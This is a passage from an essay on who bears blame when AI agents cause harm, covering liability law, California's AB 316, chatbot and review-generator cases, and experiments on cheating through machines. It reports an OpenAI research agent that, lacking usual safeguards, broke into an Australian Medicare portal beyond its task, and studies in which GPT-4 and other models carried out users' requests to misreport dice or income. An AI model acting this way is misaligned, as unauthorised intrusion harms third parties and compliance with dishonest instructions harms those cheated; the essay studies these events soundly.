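But the manager has authority over his staff and the files, and the developer has authority over neither. In Hobbes's sense, an author is someone who gives another the right to act for him. The IT company and the station let the software use the drive, and the developer did not. The developer is more like someone who writes a training manual for other firms' cleaners. If the writer tells them to throw away anything without a label, and one of them throws away a manuscript, the writer contributed to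 the loss. He should explain the rule, and he is to blame if it was a stupid one. But it would be odd to call him an author of that act when he had never heard of the manuscript.

So "part-author" fairly describes the developer's role in how the software interpreted the request, but overstates its role in the deletion. How much blame the developer deserves depends on whether the software behaved as the document describes. If it did, and the result was bad, Gareth can complain about the policy. If a model from OpenAI deleted his work in spite of the policy, the desktop example would show that the company had foreseen this kind of accident, but not that it had neglected the risk. Gareth could then ask what the company had done about it.

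A developer is responsible for how it trains its model to handle unclear requests, whether or not it publishes a description of the behavior it intends. Blaming companies more for publishing would give them a reason to keep quiet. Publication also shifts little of the responsibility to Ruth. She could have read the document, but few users will, and it describes how the developer wants the model to behave, not how reliably it does so.

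### Why an employer's liability does not simply transfer

If a human engineer at the station had carelessly deleted the interviews, the station would normally be liable, because an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of his work, even if it chose and supervised him carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The employee is liable as well, so a victim can sue either or both.

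An employer's liability for an employee's wrongs has limits. In an 1838 American case, a boy climbed onto a wagon, the driver sped up the horses, and the boy fell and was hurt. The court held that the driver's master was not liable because the master had not agreed to that way of driving. Courts now consider whether the act fell within the time and place of the job, whether it was the kind of thing the employee was hired to do, and whether the employee was at least partly trying to serve the employer. An employer is not usually liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor. Oliver Wendell Holmes found the whole doctrine hard to justify, and suggested in 1891 that it rested on a fiction that master and servant were one person.

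Software does not fit the rule of vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee has committed. The law does not recognise software as a person who can owe a duty or break one, so if we apply the rule literally, there is no wrong for the employer to be liable for. The test of whom the employee was trying to serve is also hard to apply to software. It is also unclear who would count as the employer, since the station uses the agent, the IT company runs it and the developer can change it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed papers, mentions the difficulty of determining the principal among the problems that earlier researchers have raised. One of the 21 papers, a 2020 law review article by Anat Lior, discusses an analogy with *respondeat superior*.

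A court or legislature could adopt that analogy by treating the agent like an employee and asking whether a human engineer would have been negligent in its place. That would often give sensible results, but the court or legislature would also have to choose which company should pay. Without such a rule, Gareth would usually need to show that one of the parties was itself careless or that the product was defective.

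### California's ban on one defence

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or organisations.

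The bill did not at first list the arguments still open to defendants. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyses an earlier version, reports that two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case. The Legislature added the list anyway, and the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors, reports that the amendments removed the opposition.

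If Gareth sued in California, the IT company could not defend itself by claiming that the agent had made its own decision. It could argue that nobody had reason to expect the deletion, or that Ruth had ignored a clear warning. The first argument is close to the barred defence, but it is about the company, and Gareth can answer it with evidence, such as two earlier deletions that the company knew about. Ruth could not use the barred defence either, because she used the system. Baker Botts, an American law firm, points out that a deployer cannot use this defence even if it had little insight into how the model works. The firm adds that the statute does not create strict liability (liability without proof of fault), and suggests that companies keep records of their testing and oversight.

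The Children's Advocacy Institute compares the machine to a dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the animal. The comparison is a good one, because a dog acts by itself and nobody thinks this excuses the owner. It also makes California's ban on arguing that the machine acted by itself seem less radical. The committee knew of no defendant who had ever succeeded with that argument.

### An airline's chatbot and a review generator

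The committee's example of a failed attempt to disclaim responsibility for a machine is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, required him to apply before he travelled. Air Canada refused the discount and said it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected that argument. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees.

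The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care that the information on its website was accurate, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and did not treat the chatbot as an employee. This is a simple way to hold a deployer liable without a theory of what the chatbot is, but it will not settle every case. Air Canada's mistake was easy to find because the correct policy was on the same website, whereas no page listed the files that Ruth's agent should have left alone.

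The Rytr case concerned a developer's responsibility for what customers might do with its product. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. A user typed a few words, and the software returned a detailed review, often with details the user had not supplied. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that these reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who copied and posted them, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented. One, Andrew Ferguson, objected to treating a tool as illegal because somebody might use it for fraud.

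Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the commission set the order aside. It concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

### What liability settles and what blame requires

Whether Rytr acted wrongly in 2024 by selling software that invented a customer's experiences does not depend on the commission's decision a year later to set aside its order. Legal liability, by contrast, depends partly on who is in office, what the statute covers and who can afford to pay. A legislature can sensibly make a company pay for harms it could not have prevented, because the company can insure itself and spread the cost among its customers, but this does not make the company's engineers blameworthy.

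If a court divided Gareth's compensation among the three parties, new evidence against the developer might halve Ruth's share of the bill, but she would be no less to blame. A judgment might not explain to Gareth what happened, and the companies might instead settle for $50,000 without admitting anything. If, as Kiener argues, people can be answerable without fault, all three parties would still owe him an explanation.

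### When one company fills every role

The clearest case of a developer with no separate deployer or user to blame came in June 2026, when OpenAI had trained the model, set the agent running and given it its task. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that an Australian minister released on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June (18 June in the United States). By OpenAI's account, the agent made the server run commands through the public reporting page without a password, read internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file. The company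 found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. They did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, when they emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the next afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. OpenAI said in its statement that "our models took actions we did not intend".

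Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, went further before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes his opening apology, in which he admitted that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" and that this should not have happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he explained the delay by saying staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts.

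It may well be true that nobody directed the agent to break in. OpenAI set a goal, and the agent's steps determined how it was pursued. If so, the company is not guilty of intention, the worst grade of fault, but it could still have been reckless or negligent. It chose to run a model without its usual safeguards and with a connection to the internet, so it needed to contain the model in some other way. The attack by its agents on the technology firm Hugging Face might have served as a warning, but it came three weeks later, in July. Negligence seems likely, though the public record does not settle whether the staff had earlier warnings, which is the most important thing to know about their fault in June.

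The delay is easier to judge because no unpredictable machine was involved. People at OpenAI knew by 12 August that their software had broken into a government server and that others could still find the security hole it had used, and they could have telephoned to report this. Canberra's slow response was a separate failing, and Albanese was right to ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, but neither makes the four-week delay more excusable.

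Although one company filled every role, the problem of many hands remains, since different employees presumably wrote the task, removed the safeguards and drafted the email. The public does not know who they were. An executive did answer for the company, which Kiener would count as taking responsibility, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon's apology was also better than the one from Rathbun's operator, because it did not depend on whether anyone had been harmed.

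By 10 October OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government website. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitored training runs in real time and had reported another intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the federal government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review but did not publish the findings. One recommendation is to consider requiring companies to report such incidents within a fixed time.

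Nobody has established that OpenAI committed an offence. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press, calls the legal position unclear. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's summary, claims that the agent broke no current law and reports that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The difficulty is that Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised, and there may have been no such person in this case.

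The government is therefore considering a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing this kind of harm. It has accepted the recommendations but has not created the offence. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, argued that nobody should be able to plead that they did not know the computer was loaded. His comparison with a gun suits a company that runs a model without its usual safeguards. But if the offence has no defence for a company that took every reasonable precaution, courts will convict some people who are not at fault. Duff made the same complaint about the law on polluted water. Britain's 2010 offence of failing to prevent bribery lets a company defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures, and Australia could allow the same defence.

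## Does delegating to a machine make people more willing to do wrong?

The offence that Australia is considering would punish companies for harm they did not intend and failed to prevent. People can also use a machine to do something they want done but would be ashamed to do themselves. If having a machine available makes them more willing to cheat, the fault begins before the machine does anything. Experiments with small sums of money suggest that it can have this effect, although the most striking figure overstates it.

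### Letting someone else be selfish

People already use one another in this way. In 2010 John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber published an experiment based on the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another, who has no say. Players who acted through a representative didn't have to tell anyone to be mean, because they could choose who represented them. They tended to choose someone who would give away very little, and donations fell, according to Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*.

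Jonathan Gratch and Nathanael Fast argued in *The Power to Harm*, also from 2022, that AI assistants "pave the way to unethical behavior". Fernández Domingos and colleagues, however, found that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents. In their game, group members pay into a common fund and all risk a loss if it falls short. Perhaps it matters that everyone in that game gains if the group succeeds, whereas a cheat gains at someone else's expense.

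### Rolling dice through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on cheating. In most of them, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen, reported each result, and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Everybody saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

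In Study 1, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it. Some wrote rules stating which number the program should report for each roll. Others chose whether to train it on example reports that were truthful, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest set its goal on a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Study 2, with 801 people, was the same except that those offered a program could decline it and report for themselves. About half declined, and the Study 2 figures for delegation cover only the people who used the program.

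The two studies had very similar results. The last column shows how many people would have counted as honest if everyone had chosen at random.

| How people reported | What counted as honest | Honest | Honest by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| For themselves | Ten true reports | About 95% | Almost nobody |
| By writing rules | Six truthful rules | About 75% | 1 in 46,656 |
| By choosing training data | The truthful set | About 50% | 33% |
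| By setting a goal | "Maximize accuracy" | About 15% | 14% |

The drop from 95% to 75% is the best evidence that delegation itself made a difference. It surprised Köbis and colleagues, because somebody who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie and can't claim the instruction was vague. Few of these people can have written a dishonest rule by mistake, since 14% of the rule-writers in Study 1 told the program to report a six whatever came up. That study randomly assigned people to write rules or report for themselves, so the two groups should have been about equally honest to begin with.

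The timing of the decision may explain part of the effect. People who write rules for a machine decide once, before the dice roll, while people who cheat in their own reports have to enter each false number with the true one in front of them. Some people might cheat just as readily without a machine if they could settle all ten reports beforehand. Delegation would still make cheating easier, though, because it usually involves deciding beforehand.

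### What the dial measured

The 15% figure is much harder to interpret. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. The rates were 12% in Study 1 and 16% in Study 2, and the margin of error around each includes 14%. From the honesty rate alone, we could not tell whether people were cheating or had no idea what the dial did.

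However, many people did cheat deliberately. If everyone had chosen at random, 14% would have picked "maximize profit", but 29% did in Study 1 and 43% in Study 2. The researchers counted all five middle positions as partial cheating, but someone who left an unlabelled dial near the middle may have wanted to cheat a little, or may just have been unsure what to do. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the numbers the programs reported and reached the same main findings, but turning the dial at random inflates those numbers too.

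The researchers also tried labelling the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and the results held. This shows that the results didn't depend on the original wording, but people weren't told in either version that moving the dial towards profit meant lying.

In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested labels that mentioned cheating explicitly. Two of the five researchers had worked on the original experiments, in which people delegated by writing six rules, choosing a dataset or turning a dial. The team argues that these methods differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why people cheated more with one than another, so they gave all 788 participants the same dial. With the original labels, 31% chose maximum cheating and 11% chose honesty. When the labels read "maximize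 honesty" and "maximize cheating", 20% chose maximum cheating and 30% chose honesty.

Half the participants also received a table showing what the program would report at each setting. They used it, trying seven or eight settings on average before deciding, compared with about three for everyone else, but they cheated just as much. This is evidence against the idea that people cheat through machines because they can avoid knowing what the machine will do, since many participants knew exactly what it would do and cheated anyway.

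It is less clear why the word "cheating" put people off. They may have known all along that inflated reports were dishonest, and found this harder to ignore when they saw the label. Or some may have thought, until they saw the label, that the point of the game was to make a profit, in which case they deserve less blame. The instructions were to report the rolls shown on the screen, so the first explanation probably covers more of them. Anscombe's point about descriptions applies here, because the same turn of the dial maximises both profit and cheating, and people seem to find it easier to do under the more flattering description.

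### Is it moral distance?

Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers on the original study, says that AI "creates a convenient moral distance between people and their actions", meaning that people feel less dishonest when something else does the lying. The quote is from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the research.

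That may be right, but the experiments measured what people did, and the distance is an inference from it. When the researchers asked participants about guilt and responsibility afterwards, the answers showed no clear pattern. The researchers had also predicted in Study 2 that more people would delegate if they could do so by choosing training data or setting a goal, which are easier to deny afterwards than written rules. About half delegated whichever method they had. This counts somewhat against the idea that participants were looking for cover for cheating, since people who want cover should be more willing to use a program that offers it. They may still have used the cover once they had it.

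The dice game is also unlike most tasks people give to machines, because there is no honest way to earn more than 35 cents. A landlord who wants a flat empty by June can offer the tenant money, but someone who sets the dial to "maximize profit" can earn more only through false reports. If she understands the game, she intends those reports as her means, almost as if she had written them out as rules. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who ask for something dishonest in polite language than about people who set a goal and hope the machine reaches it honestly.

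Engelmann and colleagues give a more realistic example. Few Airbnb hosts would conspire with neighbouring hosts to push up rents, but many might use a pricing program that has that effect, even after reading about the danger in a newspaper. Such a host may only want a fair price, which is an honest goal. We cannot infer from the dice experiments how many hosts would keep using the program if they learned that it was pushing up rents.

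### Asking in ordinary language

Most people who use an AI agent type a request instead of turning a dial. In Study 3, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for reporting the dice, once for a human and once for a chatbot. They also stated which numbers they expected to be reported, which showed what they had meant. By this measure, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. That is roughly the same as when people wrote rules, and far below the 85% or so who turned the dial away from accuracy.

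This is surprising because ordinary language is ideal for hinting. One instruction the researchers give as an example asks for whatever report the machine thinks is ethically correct, but tells it to consider the writer's financial interest if it is undecided. Outside readers thought 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, mostly partial cheating, so some writers either hid what they wanted or worded an honest request badly. Even by the readers' count, people asked for much less cheating in words than with the dial.

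People also did not clearly ask the chatbot for more cheating than they asked of a human. The difference was small enough to be chance, and readers who did not know whether an instruction was meant for the chatbot or the human could not see one. This does not prove that people treat the two alike, because everyone wrote both instructions in one sitting, and a person who has just asked a human to be honest may feel silly asking a chatbot to lie. Even so, we should not quote the gap between 95% and 15% as the difference between asking a machine and asking a person, because those figures compare using a machine with reporting for oneself.

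People did treat humans and machines differently when they chose who would report for them instead of writing instructions. In an additional experiment, participants saw how various humans and machines had reported die rolls in the past and picked one to report for them. They preferred dishonest humans and machines, much as Hamman's players preferred stingy representatives, but they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

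### Who says no

The much larger difference was in how often people and machines followed the instructions. Another 975 people received them and could earn up to 50 cents for matching what the writer wanted. When the writer asked for full cheating, for example with "please cheat for the maximum", 42% of these people complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. About half of the people reported the dice honestly, even though it cost them money.

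So a machine can increase cheating even if nobody becomes more willing to ask for it. The people who wrote the 780 instructions said that 110 of them asked for full cheating. At that rate, 1,000 instructions would include about 141 such requests. Humans would carry out about 59 of them and GPT-4 about 131. Some rabbis assumed that a sender might expect his messenger to refuse a sin. That expectation would have been right about half the time with these humans and hardly ever with GPT-4.

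Study 4 repeated the comparison with a kind of tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. This time they did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans. On average, they wanted a human to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%. This gap is small, though it could cost a government a lot of money if it held for real taxes. We should also treat it cautiously because the researchers excluded 257 of the 993 people they recruited, whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task. Humans carried out 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61%.

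Köbis and colleagues then tried adding a warning to the dishonest instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity" made GPT-4 mostly honest about the dice, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly went on cheating. For those three models, honest reports became the most common result only when the researchers added a flat prohibition on misreporting the dice to the end of the user's message. The same prohibition worked less well in the standing instructions, where a deployer would normally put it.

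A user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add that sentence herself. The deployer's software could add it automatically, but someone would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a separate prohibition for it. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do. Newer models won't necessarily do better, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain.

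### Taking extra trouble to involve ChatGPT

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, tested more directly whether people use a machine to feel less responsible. They gave each participant $10 to divide with a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35% chose this option, even though it made the experiment take much longer. These participants gave the stranger significantly less than the others did.

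This result doesn't seem to be only a matter of stingy people liking ChatGPT, because participants whom the researchers classed as prosocial, meaning that they cared more about other people's interests, were more likely to involve it than selfish ones. That fits the idea that people with a stronger conscience have more to gain from quieting it. People who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to use it. Tontrup and Sprigman ran a comparison in which an ordinary computer program did the same job, to separate the effect of an apparent agent from the effect of any machine.

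This is better evidence for moral distance than the dice experiments, because the participants gave up time for something that did not help them earn more. It is still indirect, because participants chose whether to use the AI, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers did not measure, such as curiosity about ChatGPT. Keeping most of a $10 gift is also a minor wrong, so the experiment shows that people were less generous, but not that they would do something as serious as forging a court notice.

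### An assistant that feels like oneself

Most of this research assumes that people behave worse through machines because they feel less involved. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft paper, argues that a highly personalised assistant could make people feel more involved and still lead to harm. Its example is an investor whose AI agent has learned from three years of her trades. The agent's choices look so much like her own that she approves them all. Under pressure from competitors, it starts exploiting less-informed traders in ways that can contribute to market manipulation. She can see the trades, but they feel like her own clever strategy, so it does not occur to her to stop them.

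The draft distinguishes this from "moral disengagement", the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people talk themselves out of guilt. People who disengage have at least half noticed the harm and find an excuse for it, such as that everyone does the same. The investor has not noticed the harm even to that degree. More information might not help her, because she already has it and does not see it as a problem.

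The draft predicts that people with a personalised assistant will feel more in charge as automation increases, up to a point, and will be slow to step in when the assistant turns aggressive. Nobody has tested this. The prediction relies on research about the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts. Some studies find that automation, such as YouTube's autoplay, weakens this feeling, while others find that well-designed automation strengthens it. The draft suggests that the result depends on how well the machine's choices fit what the person wanted. A researcher could test the prediction by giving people either a personalised or a generic assistant, letting both assistants drift into the same harmful strategy, and seeing which group intervenes first.

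If the draft is right, the investor's position is morally worse in one respect than that of someone who feels detached. She can hardly tell the traders she exploited that the machine did it, since she had been taking credit for its choices. Her best excuse is that she did not realise the trades were harmful. Familiarity makes that mistake easier to understand but does not make it blameless. Whether the excuse works depends on whether a reasonable investor would have noticed the harm.

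### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Study 1 of the dice experiments implies that roughly one in five people would report truthfully for themselves but tell a program to cheat. This estimate comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. Each participant in Studies 1 and 2 reported in only one way, so the experiments cannot identify which people would have been honest without a machine. The extra cents are the same either way, so if these people were honest only because they did not want to take money they had not earned, it should make no difference who reports the numbers. They seem to be honest partly because they dislike saying something false themselves, which delegating lets them avoid.

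That is a weakness in their honesty, but saying it exposes their true character seems too harsh. At most 25 cents was at stake, and most people who wrote rules stayed honest. In Studies 3 and 4, 74% said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future than delegate them to a human or a machine. Someone who is unreliable when using a dial can still be quite trustworthy in a conversation, and people who know this about themselves can avoid using the dial.

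We can learn more about motive from the table of previews that Engelmann and colleagues provided. With the landlord, we had to ask what he would have said if his assistant had warned him that forgery was the only way left. Participants with the table had in effect received that warning, because they could see which false numbers the program would report. Those who went ahead were prepared to accept the lie, and it would be hard for them to blame it on a vague dial.

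Delegating the payment did not make participants in Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment less responsible, whatever they felt. A participant who kept $9 and had ChatGPT deliver the payment code knew what the stranger would get and could have given more, so she fully met both the knowledge and control conditions. If feeling less responsible made her less responsible, she could make herself less blameworthy for any selfish act by finding a more comfortable way to do it. Feelings can also be wrong in the other direction, as with Williams's lorry driver, who feels terrible about a death for which he is not to blame.

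A feeling of distance can still be accurate. Ruth had less control over which files her software deleted than if she had deleted them by hand, so she might reasonably feel less guilty about the loss than if she had picked out Gareth's interviews herself. But her reduced control counts in her favour, not the feeling. And if she arranged not to know what the software would do, that wilful ignorance counts against her, however relaxed she felt.

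The people who design the controls are also responsible for their wording. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that help people claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions, and always letting people do the task themselves if they prefer. Changing a label costs a company almost nothing. If a company learns that customers cheat less when its software labels cheating as cheating, but keeps the word "profit" because it sells better, the company is to blame for that. A customer who then cheats is no less to blame, even if other people punish her less because she lied through a machine.

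## Whom do observers blame?

Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more readily through a machine. If onlookers are also more forgiving when somebody acts through a machine, people have another reason to use one. In experiments with human go-betweens, onlookers were often much more forgiving of the person who used the go-between. The results for machines seem to conflict, partly because some researchers compare blame for the machine with blame for its user, while others compare it with blame for a person doing the same job.

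### Letting someone else be unfair

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. Each group had 20 points to divide, and each point was worth three Swiss francs. One player, the principal, could choose a fair split, which gave everyone five points, or an unfair one, which gave nine each to the principal and a second player and one each to the two receivers. The principal could instead leave the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. Afterwards, one of the receivers could give up a point to take away up to seven from the other players.

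If the principal chose the unfair split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. If he delegated and the executor chose it, they took 1.31 points from him and 3.96 from the executor. Principals could therefore expect to keep more by delegating (5.93 points) than by choosing the fair split (4.80) or the unfair one (4.73) themselves. About 56% of principals delegated when receivers could punish, but only 17% did when receivers could not. When other students played the game ten times, principals delegated more often in the later rounds, and receivers did not become harsher towards them.

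Some of this leniency is reasonable, because a principal who delegates risks the unfair split but doesn't make it certain. Of the executors, 40% chose it. If punishment were proportional to this risk, the principal would lose an average of about 40% of 4.27 points, or 1.7. He lost about 0.7 on average, including the cases where the executor chose fairly. Receivers had to guess how executors would behave, but the risk could explain all of the leniency only if they expected far fewer than 40% to choose the unfair split.

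In another version, the principal could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. If it did, receivers took 2.98 points from him, compared with 4.64 if he had chosen the unfair split himself. Averaged over both outcomes, he lost about 1.5 points, slightly less than the 1.9 that the risk alone would suggest (40% of 4.64). So receivers punished delegating to a die roughly in proportion to the risk, and punished a principal much less for delegating to a person. That fits Hart and Honoré's view that we stop tracing a harm back when we reach somebody's free choice, since a die makes no choices.

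But the intermediary's free choice cannot be the whole explanation. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which one player could take $10 from an intermediary, who had no say and was left with nothing to share with a third person. Observers still punished this player less than one who kept $10 from the third person directly.

### Seeing both cases at once

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation, which raised the price, increasing some patients' monthly costs from $160 to $1,100. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) based an experiment on this case in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*. Some participants read that a large company had raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill, and rated its behaviour 6.85 on a scale from 1 (not at all unethical) to 10. Others read that it had sold the rights to a smaller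 company, which raised the price to $15. They rated the large company's behaviour only 5.05, although patients paid more.

People who saw both versions together reversed this judgment and thought selling the rights was worse. The same happened with stories about toxic waste and air pollution.

The people who read only about the sale may have assumed that the large company had not expected the price to rise. To check this, Paharia and colleagues fixed the new price at $9 and told some participants more about what the company knew and controlled. Each of the 518 participants read one version. They rated the company 7.45 for raising the price itself, 5.85 for selling the rights, and 6.35 for selling them when it knew what the buyer would charge. In the last version, the company kept the drug and paid a smaller firm to sell it for $9 under the smaller firm's name. The company had full control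 over the price, but participants still rated it only 6.62.

Another 43 people rated all four versions side by side. They were more lenient only towards the company that sold the rights without any mention of what it knew, which they rated 4.56. The other three averages were between 5.7 and 6.0, so any difference among them is probably small, though a group this size could fail to detect a small one.

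### An AI system robs a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people judge a user whose AI system commits a crime. Participants read that, after a user had talked to it, an AI system hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and caused millions of dollars in losses. They then rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 for blame, for how far each had caused the losses, and for how far each could have foreseen them. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without the user, and without the AI.

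In the main experiment, what Brown had said varied. These are the average ratings for blame:

| What Brown told the AI | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To "generate money quickly" by infiltrating accounts at the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| To "generate money quickly" | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Only that he wanted funds for a political campaign | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The ratings for causing and foreseeing the losses followed the same pattern. Most people therefore seem to think it matters a great deal whether someone specifies a deed or only sets a goal. The effect is probably smaller than the table suggests, though, because the story called Brown "a malicious user" when he specified the hacking but not when he only asked for money. The word "malicious" alone may have added several points.

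Ratings of Brown's blame averaged 49.7 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points, so the average does not mean that people agreed he was about half to blame. The story leaves out what Brown would have said if the AI had told him its plan, so some participants may have pictured an innocent man and others one who would not have cared.

The bottom row is odder because participants blamed Brown almost exactly as much as when he had asked for money, even though he gave no instruction and the AI chose both the goal and the means. Perhaps they thought he should have been more careful about what he told the machine, or they were unsure and chose a number near the middle. It is hard to think of a good reason to blame him as much as someone who set the AI to work.

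The wording of the stories also encouraged people to blame the AI. When Brown only asked for money, participants read that it "took the initiative" and "decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts. They might have blamed it less if they had read that the software produced a series of commands that broke into the bank.

### The human and the machine change places

In the next study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI instructed Brown and he hacked the bank. Combining the two studies shows how much blame a human and an AI received for the same part in the crime:

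| Part in the crime | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank as told | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Decided to hack the bank after being told only to make money | 94 | 74 |

In every part, the human received 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI. The gap was largest for following an explicit order. Participants seem to have thought that a human can refuse such an order, while a machine has less choice. Brown, the human, received as much blame for following the AI's order as for giving the order himself, so participants did not accept obedience as an excuse.

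The figures in each row come from separate groups of people, and those in the reversed study were about seven years older on average. The age gap is unlikely to explain differences this large.

### A careless developer and a machine in two parts

Elish argued that blame tends to fall on the human closest to a machine, even when the company behind it is more at fault. Carro and Lagnado tested how people assign blame when they are also told about the developer. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the system after its own tests showed that it could suggest ways to attack banks. Participants rated Brown's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49.

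In the other version, Brown only asked for money, and the developer had not tested the system properly. The developer got the most blame (82), followed by the AI (68) and Brown (36). Brown had received about 50 when the developer was not mentioned. His blame fell even though in this version he was also at fault for going shopping and leaving the AI unsupervised, when the developer expected users to watch it.

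So these participants did not treat the user as a moral crumple zone. Elish may still be right about real accidents. The operators in her cases were at the controls, whereas Brown had only typed a request. Participants also read a plain statement of what the developer had done wrong, which the public often learns only after a long investigation, if at all. The study does not show how people would judge a careful developer.

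The last experiment left the developer out and described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the crime and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had ordered the hacking, this made little difference. When he had only asked for money, in the same words as in the earlier stories, his blame fell from about 50 to 28, while the language model received 70 and the tool 79. Part of the fall may be due to leaving out his political campaign, which the earlier story mentioned. But the first of the five studies also left out the campaign, and he received 45 there, so the omission does not explain the remaining drop of 17 points.

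All five studies used variations on one bank robbery, with about 50 to 80 people in each group, recruited online in Britain and the United States. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people for the main experiment, but the three groups add up to 162. An error of three would hardly change the averages. Using only one scenario is a more serious limit, because people might react differently to a forged letter or a deleted folder.

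### Why other studies seem to disagree

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with real money. Participants solved picture puzzles, and then each decided whether their own score or an executor's would affect what another person earned. The executor was either another participant or an algorithm programmed to do as well as the people in the room. The person affected could then raise or cut the pay of the participant who had made the decision.

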